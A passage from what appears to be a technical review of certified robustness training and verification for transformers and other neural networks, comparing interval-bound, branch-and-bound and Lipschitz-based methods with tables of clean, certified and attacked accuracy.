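| LSTM | IBP+Backward | 79.4 ± 1.47 | 76.6 ± 1.42 |

The transformer was also easier to certify after ordinary training. The ordinarily trained LSTM had higher clean accuracy, at 84.9%, but none of the bounds Xu and colleagues tried could certify it on more than 0.6% of sentences, even against a single substitution.

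A likely reason is the length of the calculation. An LSTM reading 32 words repeats its multiplications 32 times in a row, and each step can widen the intervals passed to the next. Jia and colleagues suspected the same cause when their LSTM did worse than their other film-review classifiers. A one-layer transformer handles all 32 words in a single round of attention. Stacking more layers would lengthen its calculation, so the stability of a one-layer transformer is weak evidence that a twelve-layer one would be stable.

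The learning rates also make the comparison less clear. The transformer's was ten times lower, which may have reduced the variation by itself.

With so much variation, small differences between LSTM results mean little. Xu and colleagues also report a single IBP run on the LSTM under a training budget of one, with 78.2% certified accuracy. IBP training does not use the budget, so this run followed the same procedure as in the table, yet its result is two points above the average. With linear bounds throughout and a budget of one, the LSTM's certified accuracy fell from 77.3% at one substitution to 72.0% at six, a steeper drop than the transformer's.

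### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees hold only for the substitutes on the list. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker knows more substitutes than the defender. They trained convolutional classifiers on a random subset of each word's substitutes, then certified the classifiers against the full set. As the subset shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly with plain IBP training but was more stable with their specially trained word vectors.

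The substitution lists are also quite restrictive. In the 50,000-word vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 words have no substitutes, so the attacker cannot change them. The language model removes more substitutes in each sentence. A certified sentence may still be vulnerable to a typo, a deleted word or a paraphrase.

SST-2 sentences are short, and the transformer's input was at most 32 tokens. IMDB film reviews can run to hundreds of words. Longer texts loosen the interval bound on softmax because the upper bounds on the attention weights can sum to as much as the number of tokens.

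Most pretrained transformers split words into fragments, which creates another problem for IBP. If a word is one token and its synonym is two, the substitution changes the length of the input and shifts every later token, so one box per token no longer covers all the possible substitutions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes IBP-based methods as inapplicable to models that take characters or word fragments as input. That is too strong for characters, since *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* includes character-level experiments with typos.

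### Certifying changes in length

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, trained a transformer against an attacker who can lengthen the text by duplicating up to two words and can also replace up to two with synonyms. Their method, ARC-Tran, combines each word's vector with the vector of every position the word might move to. It keeps separate intervals for each position and each set of changes made so far.

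Their network is decoder-only, like GPT models, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This lets them calculate attention as a running average. After each token, the average is updated by

new average = old average + s × (value of the new token − old average)

where s is the new token's share of all the attention given so far. The final average equals the ordinary attention output exactly, but its interval bounds can be much tighter. In the earlier example with 32 tokens whose values are all 1, the difference in brackets is always zero. The output therefore stays at exactly 1, while standard IBP gives [0.04, 14.1]. The formula has the constraint that the weights add up to one built into it.

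To tighten the bounds further, ARC-Tran also bounds a rearranged version of the formula and keeps the overlap of the two intervals. The method is slower than ordinary attention because a GPU has to calculate a running average step by step, whereas it can process all the tokens of ordinary attention at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested a network with one layer, two heads and no layer normalisation on SST-2. The budget was small enough that they could check every altered version of each sentence and also measure the true worst-case accuracy.

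| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | True worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| Data augmentation | 80.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| HotFlip augmentation | 79.8% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| ARC-Tran | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

Certified training raised certified accuracy by about 56 points but true worst-case accuracy by only about 9, so on this task it mainly made robustness provable. Certified accuracy was still about 8 points below true worst-case accuracy. Training on examples from HotFlip, a gradient-based attack on text, produced a network almost as robust as the one from certified training, but the bounds could prove very little of that robustness.

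The transformer also had higher certified and worst-case accuracy than an LSTM from the same group's earlier work, though its clean accuracy was lower. Zhang and colleagues, who describe their results as preliminary, suggest that transformers may be more robust or easier to verify than LSTMs. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

### Attempts with BERT

No published work from 2021 to 2026 seems to report useful certified accuracy from deterministic certified training of a text transformer that is pretrained or has more than one layer. In the clearest attempt, which failed, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) applied IBP training to BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer. Their paper, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, lists BERT's certified accuracy under this training as "N.A." on two review datasets. They explained that the interval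 bounds grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use.

Attention is not the only possible cause of that failure. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, and its layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which can make intervals explode even in a shallow network.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to certify a classifier that contains BERT without passing intervals through it:

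1. A shallow convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector, and IBP bounds how far word substitutions can move that vector.
2. The classifier adds random noise to the vector many times and passes each noisy copy through a small decoder and BERT, which votes for a class.
3. If one class wins by a large enough margin, no movement within the IBP bound can change the winner.

This technique, called randomised smoothing, gives a weaker guarantee. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty, requires about 30,000 noisy copies of the text, and applies to the outcome of the vote, not to a single run of BERT.

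Wang and colleagues compared their convolutional classifier with this method, using the substitution lists from Jia and colleagues. The table combines certified accuracies from their work and from Zhao and colleagues.

| Training | Network | Guarantee | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Convolutional | Deterministic | 83.8% | 68.6% |
| IBP | BERT | Deterministic | N.A. | N.A. |
| Zhao and colleagues' smoothing | BERT with a convolutional encoder | 99.9% confidence | 90.6% | 76.5% |
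| IBP with Wang and colleagues' word vectors | Convolutional | Deterministic | 93.7% | 84.8% |

The small convolutional network did best on both datasets, so BERT's greater ability has not yet led to higher certified accuracy on these tasks. Wang and colleagues say that their method does not extend to BERT because interval bounds on attention are too loose, though they planned to try it on transformers in future work.

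Other researchers have certified text transformers only after training. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) did this for long sequences in which the attacker can replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Although certifying a network after training is an easier problem than certified training, the networks are still often small. In their work on interpretability, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, compared with about 110 million in standard BERT.

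## Vision transformers trained with a small interval-bound term

Training and verification can use different bounds. Developers can train a network mainly against attacks, add a small IBP loss to keep its bounds from growing too wide, and then certify it with a slower verifier. The α,β-CROWN team trained a vision transformer this way for VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification programs, which has used it since 2023. It is hard to tell how much the IBP loss helps, because the only network paired with it in the competition also differs in several other ways. Similar transformers trained without any IBP loss are also fairly easy to certify at a small radius.

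### The two competition networks

These are the two CIFAR-10 vision transformers mentioned earlier, which use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give the models' settings in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| | PGD only | PGD with an IBP term |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
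| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the IBP loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The networks have about 70,000 parameters each, roughly a sixtieth as many as BERT-tiny. Their small size is a likely reason for their low clean accuracy, since a much larger convolutional network with PGD training reached 84.5% at 2/255. The IBP term does not explain the low accuracy, because the network trained without it is the less accurate of the two.

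### What a weight of 0.01 does

The second network's training loss is roughly

loss under attack + 0.01 × IBP loss

which is almost the same as MTL-IBP with α = 0.01. When the bounds are loose, the IBP loss is about equal to the shortfall, meaning the amount by which the highest upper limit of any wrong class exceeds the lower limit of the correct one.

If the shortfall is 1,000, the IBP term adds 10 to the total loss, and halving the shortfall lowers the loss by 5. That reduction is more than twice the loss of a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes, so training strongly favours narrower bounds. If the shortfall is 10, halving it lowers the loss by only 0.05, and the loss under attack largely determines the next updates. An IBP proof requires a shortfall below zero. A weight of 0.01 therefore removes enormous bounds but does little to make the network certifiable by IBP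 itself.

Narrower intervals can still help a stronger verifier, because they fix the sign of more ReLU inputs and tighten the bounds on attention scores. They may not help, though, because training can fit a network to one kind of bound without making it easier to certify with another, as happened with the small IBP-trained convolutional network described earlier. Measuring the widths of the transformer's score intervals with and without the IBP term would show whether the term has its intended effect.

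The network suggests that an IBP loss can be computed through three layers of attention without ruining training. De Palma and colleagues needed a far smaller weight on this loss for their 18-layer convolutional network, but they trained at a radius of 8/255. The vision transformer has fewer layers and was trained at an eighth of that radius, so its bounds should be far smaller. Neither competition network was trained with most of the weight on the IBP loss, as the text transformers were, so they don't show what happens in that case.

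### How the verifier completes the proof

α,β-CROWN starts from linear bounds and tightens them separately for each image. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended it to the operations in a transformer.

Their first change concerns the planes that bound a product. Besides the lower plane given earlier, a second one is equally valid:

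xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound, so the verifier can adjust the weights by gradient ascent to maximize the final bound on the margin. For the square of a number in [−1, 2], the first plane has a minimum of −5 and the second has a minimum of −8. Weighting the first by 2/3 and the second by 1/3 gives a constant −2, which matches the interval bound.

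If the adjusted bounds still do not prove the result, the verifier divides the problem into cases. This is called branch-and-bound, and Shi and colleagues named their version GenBaB:

1. The verifier picks an activation that feeds a nonlinear operation, and a point inside that activation's interval.
2. It creates two subproblems, one for the values below the point and one for those above it.
3. It bounds the margin again in each subproblem, using lines and planes drawn over the smaller interval.
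4. It discards every subproblem in which the margin is provably positive and keeps dividing the rest. When none are left, the image is certified. If time runs out first, the result is unknown.

A ReLU needs only one split, at zero, because it is linear on each side. A product stays nonlinear after any number of splits, but each split tightens its bounding planes. The largest error of each plane is one interval's width times the other's, so halving one interval halves the error.

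For many other functions, the midpoint is not the best place to split, so GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance by minimising the area between the upper and lower lines, and stores them in a table. This is done once per network and takes about 12 minutes for a vision transformer. To choose which activation to split, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved during the first attempt to estimate how much each split would help. This takes much less computation than trying every split in full.

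### Competition results

The competition tests both networks at a radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN-style bounds could certify, as well as those on which a strong PGD attack with 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points succeeded. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. Each program had 100 seconds per image.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN certified 125 of the 200 images, or 62.5%. Two other programs, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, certified 83 and 67. None of the three found a counterexample, so the status of the remaining images is unknown.

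The competition's results table combines the two networks, so it doesn't show which was easier to verify. Since each network contributes 100 images, α,β-CROWN must have certified at least 25 for each.

The 62.5% is also not a certified accuracy, because the benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN already certifies, as well as images that the network misclassifies or that an attack succeeds on. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack succeeds on 100 of those. If plain CROWN certifies 300 of the other 500, the benchmark draws on the remaining 200, and certifying 62.5% of these would bring certified accuracy to 42.5%. If plain CROWN certifies 450, only 50 images remain, and the same 62.5% would bring certified accuracy to 48.1%.

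For the same reason, separate scores for the two networks would not show whether the IBP term helps. The first filter removes more images when a network is easier to certify, which leaves a harder set for the competition. A successful IBP term could therefore lower the network's score.

The other differences between the networks pull in various directions:

- **Training radius.** The PGD-only network trained at twice the test radius, which should make it more robust in the test and probably costs it some clean accuracy. The other network trained at exactly the test radius.
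- **Depth.** The network with the IBP term has an extra layer, and bounds usually loosen from layer to layer.
- **Patches.** It also has four times as many patches, which can loosen the interval bound on softmax. But more patches do not always make certification harder. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi cut their images of handwritten zeros and ones into 49 patches instead of 16, the share that plain CROWN certified at a radius of 0.03 more than doubled, to 46.5%.

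A fair test of the IBP term would be to train the same transformer with and without it at the same radius, then certify both on the same unfiltered test images.

The filtering can also hide false proofs. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that a rival program, Marabou, was unsound on these transformers. Marabou passed the problem to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Kaulen and colleagues warn in the 2025 competition report that a benchmark with almost no known counterexamples is unlikely to expose such an error.

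### Transformers trained without the interval term

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four other vision transformers, all trained only with PGD at 1/255. They again used CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 1/255 and removed images that were too easy or whose classification an attack could change. They kept up to 100 images per network and allowed 300 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images certified.

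| Layers | Heads | Images tested | No splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | Splitting any operation (GenBaB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB certified 242 of the 300 images (81%), adjusted linear bounds without splitting certified 22, and DeepT, the transformer verifier by Bonaert and colleagues, certified two. So at this radius, PGD training and a strong verifier are enough to certify most of the difficult images without an IBP term. The PGD-trained convolutional networks that Gowal and colleagues failed to certify in 2018 were much larger and were tested at twice the radius, but verifiers have also improved greatly since then.

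Comparing the 81% with the competition's 62.5% doesn't show that the IBP term does harm, because the time limits, image selection and networks all differ. One of the two competition networks also had no IBP term.

Nearly all of the gain from splitting came from the ReLUs. Splitting only the ReLUs certified 235 images, and also splitting the operations inside attention certified seven more. One explanation is that attention bounds are already fairly tight at a radius of 1/255, so most of the remaining looseness comes from the feedforward layers. Another is that splits inside attention are less effective because they never make a product or an exponential exactly linear. If the first explanation is right, a training method for small radii might gain more from fixing the signs of ReLU inputs than from narrowing the bounds on attention scores.

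These four networks may also have kept the division in layer normalisation. Shi and colleagues list squares and square roots among the operations in their vision transformers, and layer normalisation needs these operations but batch normalisation does not. If the networks did keep the division, it is less of an obstacle for a strong verifier at a small radius than it appears from the interval calculations.

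The transformers were much easier to certify than recurrent networks. Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of training on CIFAR-10 to two LSTMs, which read each image as a sequence of four patches. GenBaB certified only 20 of 100 images for one LSTM and 14 for the other. The text results in the previous section also suggested that transformers are easier to certify.

### Larger networks

GenBaB does not succeed on every attention network. Shi and colleagues also applied it to three single-layer attention networks by Wei and colleagues, using 500 handwritten digits and a radius of 0.02.

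| Network | Certified by Wei and colleagues' bounds | Certified by GenBaB | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 232 | 482 |

GenBaB left 13 images undecided on the small network and 24 on the medium one. It left 250 undecided on the large network, even though the attack failed on more images there than on either of the other two. A stronger verifier can make up for loose bounds only while the number of cases it must check stays manageable, and larger networks have more activations to split.

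Searching through cases is also slow. In selected experiments on small attention networks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that branch-and-bound with α,β-CROWN took 268 to 395 seconds per trial, while their own verifier, which uses the exact softmax bound, took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds. Their verifier matched or beat branch-and-bound in these comparisons, so better bounds on attention could replace some of the search. These bounds still become loose as the radius grows. On the 16-patch network for zeros and ones, the exact bound certified 91.6% of correctly classified images at a radius of 0.02 and 26.0% at 0.05.

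## Training against bounds on derivatives and Lipschitz constants

The methods so far bound a network's output as one particular input varies within its perturbation set. Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how fast the output can change. If a network never amplifies a change by more than a known factor, a small enough change to the input cannot overturn a clear prediction. Researchers have tried this on transformers by penalising bounds on derivatives and by limiting the Lipschitz constant, a single bound on sensitivity that holds for all inputs. They have trained much larger networks this way than with IBP, but some of the figures they call certified only measure robustness to attacks.

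### Penalising the derivatives of attention

In *ART*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) train transformers with a penalty on their Attention Sensitivity Tensor. Each entry bounds the size of one derivative, that of a number in the attention output at position i with respect to a number in the input vector at position j, for every input in a chosen range. Within that range, an output number changes by at most the sum of each input number's change multiplied by its entry.

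Changing token j's vector affects the output by changing the token's value and by changing the scores, which moves attention from some tokens to others. Bouri and colleagues write the derivative as a formula with a term for each effect and bound it with interval arithmetic. Their softmax rule is looser than the one from Jia and colleagues because it bounds the numerator and denominator separately. In the earlier example with 32 tokens and score intervals of width 3.2, their rule gives an upper bound of 0.77 on each weight, compared with 0.44 for Jia and colleagues' rule.

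The training loss is

(1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × sum of all entries, over all attention layers

They fine-tuned the standard twelve-layer BERT with this loss and attacked it on 1,000 test examples per dataset. The attacks could change up to 40% of the words in a text.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
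| IMDB film reviews | ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI question pairs | Ordinary | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI question pairs | ART | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

These are large gains for almost no loss of clean accuracy, but every figure in the table measures accuracy under an attack, and a stronger search over the same substitutions could lower any of them. The 85.3% is therefore not directly comparable to the 84.8% that Wang and colleagues certified on IMDB with a small convolutional network. The two results also used different lists of substitutes.

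The image results come from weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, ART raised a small vision transformer's accuracy under a short version of PGD from 22.4% to 48.3%. The undefended transformer's 22.4% suggests that the short attack missed many adversarial examples, since Gowal and colleagues' ordinary network fell to 0.0% at the same radius under a longer PGD attack.

It is also unclear what the penalty computes in practice. For reviews of 256 tokens, the full tensor has about 3.2 billion entries per attention head, yet ART added only about two seconds to a 4.5-minute training epoch. The code presumably uses a summary of the tensor that takes much less computation.

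Bouri and colleagues report that, in one layer of a vision transformer, the sum of the entries fell from 833 to 0.041. Taken at face value, moving every number in the layer's input by 1 would change all its outputs by at most 0.041 combined. The attention layer would be almost constant, and the network would have to rely on its residual connections, which is one of the shortcuts predicted earlier for IBP training. Removing the attention layers from the trained network and measuring its accuracy again would test this.

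### The certified radius in the appendix

For each text, Bouri and colleagues also compute a radius within which they say the prediction provably stays the same. They get this radius by dividing the margin between the top two logits by an estimate of how fast the top logit can change. On IMDB, they report 99.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 in the space of word vectors and 93.8% at a radius of 1.

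The 99.4% is higher than the model's clean accuracy of 91.9%, so it cannot be certified accuracy as defined in this field. It is instead the share of predictions that stay the same, whether or not they are correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong prediction can be stable too.

The derivation also has gaps. It requires the top logit to fall by less than the margin but ignores any rise in the other logits. If the top two logits are 2 and 1, and a change lowers the first by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6, the prediction flips even though the top logit fell by less than the margin of 1. The formula uses the gradient of the logit at the original input, but the proof requires a bound on the gradient that holds throughout the radius. The formula also assumes that the input affects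 the logits only through the attention output, which is false for BERT because its residual connections bypass attention. Since the reported radii also rely on an approximation of the tensor, they are best read as estimates of stability.

### Growth bounds

ART extends the Growth Bound Matrix, an earlier idea from the same group that limits the first derivatives of a whole layer or recurrent cell. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduced the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer kind of sequence model. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add limits on second derivatives, which measure how fast the first derivatives change, but derive them only for LSTMs and convolutional networks. Neither paper provides evidence about transformers.

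For a change of size δ in a single input, their bound on the change in the output is

M × |δ| + ½ × T × δ²

where M limits the first derivative and T limits the second. They describe the result as tighter than a first-order bound. But M already holds over the whole range of inputs, so M × |δ| is a valid bound by itself and the second term can only loosen it. Take the function x² for x between −1 and 1, where M and T are both 2. Moving from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.25. The first-order bound is 1, and the combined bound is 1.25. Using the actual derivative at the starting point, which is 0, in place of M would give exactly 0.25.

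Penalising second derivatives might still make training more robust. A convolutional network on Yahoo questions reaches 90.7% accuracy under an attack called PSO, 23.4 points above the Growth Bound Matrix. This main result is described as "certified robust accuracy", but according to the results table it is accuracy under attack, measured on 1,000 examples that the network had already classified correctly. The network's clean accuracy is only 63.3%, so it gets about 57% of all examples right under attack.

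The 23.4-point lead may not be real either. No earlier method scores higher than its own clean accuracy, which suggests that the earlier scores are percentages of all test examples. If so, the Growth Bound Matrix's 67.3% is directly comparable to the newer method's 57%, and the newer method is about ten points worse.

### Why ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times as much as the inputs do. For a classifier, this gives a certificate almost for free. If changes are measured by their Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

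margin between the top two logits / (√2 × L)

Computing it takes one ordinary run of the network. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a Lipschitz constant L for the whole network. The constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU has constant 1. Many designs therefore keep this factor at most 1 for every matrix and train the network to produce large margins.

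Attention does not fit this scheme because it multiplies queries by keys. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any of the usual norms. Softmax is not the cause, since its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

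Their argument can be illustrated with three single-number tokens, 0, s and −s, each serving as its own query, key and value. The token at 0 has a score of zero with every token, so it attends to all three equally and outputs their average, 0. A small change to this token changes its scores in proportion to s, which shifts attention between values that are s away from the average. The derivative of the token's output with respect to the token is therefore 2s²/3 + 1/3, which is about 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

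IBP avoids this problem because it only considers inputs within a box. Kim and colleagues point out that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, but the constant then depends on how large the inputs can be. They propose using L2 attention instead, where the score is the negative squared distance between the query and the key, and the same matrix produces both. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but their bound on it grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

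The division in layer normalisation is an obstacle here too. LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz transformer, leaves it out, as Shi and colleagues did for linear bounds.

### Vision models with Lipschitz certificates

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from pretrained vision transformers and alternates between a step that lowers the Lipschitz bound and a step meant to preserve the clean accuracy of the pretrained weights. The networks use L2 attention.

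Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, remove attention. Their network, LipShiFT, instead mixes information between neighbouring patches by shifting some channels sideways, an operation with no learned weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also drop the division in normalisation and train for large margins, with a ramp-up over the first two-thirds of training.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, as Menon and colleagues report them. CHORD LiResNet is the strongest convolutional network in their comparison.

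| Network | How it mixes patches or pixels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LipShiFT, with extra generated images | Shifts | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | |
| CHORD LiResNet, with extra generated images | Convolutions | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

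CertViT, the only network here with attention, has by far the lowest certified accuracy. Its training also differs, so the table does not isolate the effect of attention. Gupta and Verma say that CertViT networks beat the best Lipschitz-trained networks on certified accuracy, but the table shows the opposite. LipShiFT certifies far more images, but it has no attention, so its results are little evidence of whether attention can be certified. It also trails a convolutional network of the same size by 13 points on CIFAR-10.

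LipShiFT's certificates are also in doubt because Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate, the share of activations that training randomly switches off. This is valid only if the finished network scales its activations down to match. PyTorch, which they used, normally leaves activations unscaled after training, in which case the true constant is larger than the reported one and some certificates are invalid. In their tests, the highest dropout rate gave the best certified accuracy and the worst clean accuracy, which they attribute to this rescaling. LipShiFT had 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a set of strong attacks, which is consistent with the certified 63.2% but doesn't prove it.

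The largest Lipschitz models also avoid attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified image classifiers to more than a billion parameters and reports better clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on four datasets, including ImageNet. It uses shifts instead of attention because attention's Lipschitz constant is not straightforward to control. In an October 2026 review of the field, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

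### Language models with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept dot-product attention and trained language models whose Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. They made four main changes:

- They capped the size of the word vectors and, after every training step, limited how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Together these caps limit the inputs to attention, which makes its constant finite.
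- They divided the attention scores by the length of the key vector instead of its square root.
- They removed layer normalisation.
- They replaced each residual connection with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N) × input + (1/N) × block output, where N is the number of layers.

The last change matters because an ordinary residual connection adds the constants of its two branches. If every block has constant 1, the bound doubles at each block, reaching about 17 million after 24 blocks, whereas with the weighted average it stays at 1.

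They tested the method on a model trained on internet text, with 145 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Cap on how far a matrix can stretch a vector | Lipschitz bound | Token accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
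| No cap (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the ordinary model took four times as much training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything. Once the matrices can stretch vectors by more than a factor of 1, the bound grows quickly because the constants multiply from block to block. With that factor capped at 16, the constant of a single feedforward block can reach about 227, and attention's constant also grows with the size of the token vectors.

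The model's real sensitivity is probably far below the worst case that the bound allows. The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But they did not certify any predictions, and a low measured activation does not prove that the model's sensitivity is low.

Even a bound of 10 is weaker than it sounds, because it measures vectors by their root-mean-square size. If it also applies to GPT-2's roughly 50,000 logits, the gap between two logits could change by up to about 3,200 times the change in the word vectors. A top logit that leads by 1 would then be guaranteed to stay on top only for changes up to about 0.0003, while the word vectors have size up to 1. Replacing a word with a synonym usually causes a much larger change.

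On an easier task, a small bound did little harm to performance. A model with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, and its loss was lower than a public baseline's, though the baseline may not have been well tuned. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) give a theoretical reason for optimism in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*. They design a modified attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the token being processed, and prove that transformers built from it can approximate any function in a corresponding class of limited sensitivity. They do not show whether language prediction belongs to that class, or whether training would find such a network.

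### How they compare with interval training

| Method | What it bounds | For which inputs | Largest transformer tested | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Derivatives of each attention layer | A chosen range | BERT, 12 layers | Survival of attacks |
| Growth bounds | First and second derivatives | A chosen range | None | Survival of attacks |
| CertViT | Output change per unit of input change (ℓ2) | All inputs | 12 layers, with L2 attention | Certified accuracy |
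| Newhouse and colleagues | The same, in root-mean-square size | All inputs with capped word vectors | 145 million parameters | Token accuracy at a given bound |
| IBP training | The output itself | One input and its perturbation set | 1 layer on text | Certified accuracy |

Lipschitz bounds take little compute partly because they ignore the particular input, which also makes them loose. When changes are measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the three layers of the small ReLU network from the beginning have Lipschitz constants 7, 6 and 3, so the whole network's constant is at most 126. At the input (0, 1) the output is 6. For a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz bound puts the output between −6.6 and 18.6, which is too wide to prove that the output stays positive, while IBP gives [4.7, 7.3]. On a plain ReLU network, IBP's bounds in this norm are never looser than those from the product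 of the layers' constants.

The ℓ2 norm favours Lipschitz-based training, because IBP has to enclose a round perturbation set in a box, while a matrix that preserves lengths passes the set on without loss. Certified accuracies under different norms are also hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers changes of at most 0.65/255 per value if every value may change at once, which is less than the 1/255 used in the verification competition. Conversely, a guarantee at 1/255 per value covers an ℓ2 radius of only 1/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation can be concentrated in a single value.

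For text, Lipschitz training has no result comparable to the one-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues certified on 77.4% of film-review sentences. IBP training has no results at the scale of BERT, where ART makes a model much harder to fool with almost no downside and without knowing the attacker's list of synonyms. The approaches could also be combined by training Xu and colleagues' transformer with ART's penalty and certifying it with linear bounds. This would show whether lower attention sensitivity leads to more proofs of robustness or only to fewer successful attacks.

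## How much accuracy certified training costs, and why

Certified training has lowered clean accuracy by between 3.5 percentage points, on the film-review sentences of SST-2, and more than 35, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues measured the drop on SST-2, and Jia and colleagues measured it on SNLI and IMDB reviews. For CIFAR-10, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with six certified methods and tuned each method systematically. Melis and colleagues used the same network and software library for their newer method, AD-CERT, so the table compares it with the same ordinarily trained network.

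| Task and network | Certified training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, certified training | Points lost | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, one-layer transformer | IBP+Backward | 82.0% | 78.5% | 3.5 | 77.4% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | IBP | 83% | 79% | 4 | 72.7% |
| IMDB, convolutional | IBP | 89% | 81% | 8 | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255, convolutional | IBP | 91.3% | 67.5% | 23.8 | 56.0% |
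| | MTL-IBP | 91.3% | 78.8% | 12.5 | 64.4% |
| | AD-CERT | 91.3% | 79.2% | 12.1 | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, convolutional | IBP | 91.3% | 48.5% | 42.8 | 35.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 91.3% | 54.3% | 37.0 | 35.4% |
| | AD-CERT | 91.3% | 53.7% | 37.6 | 35.8% |

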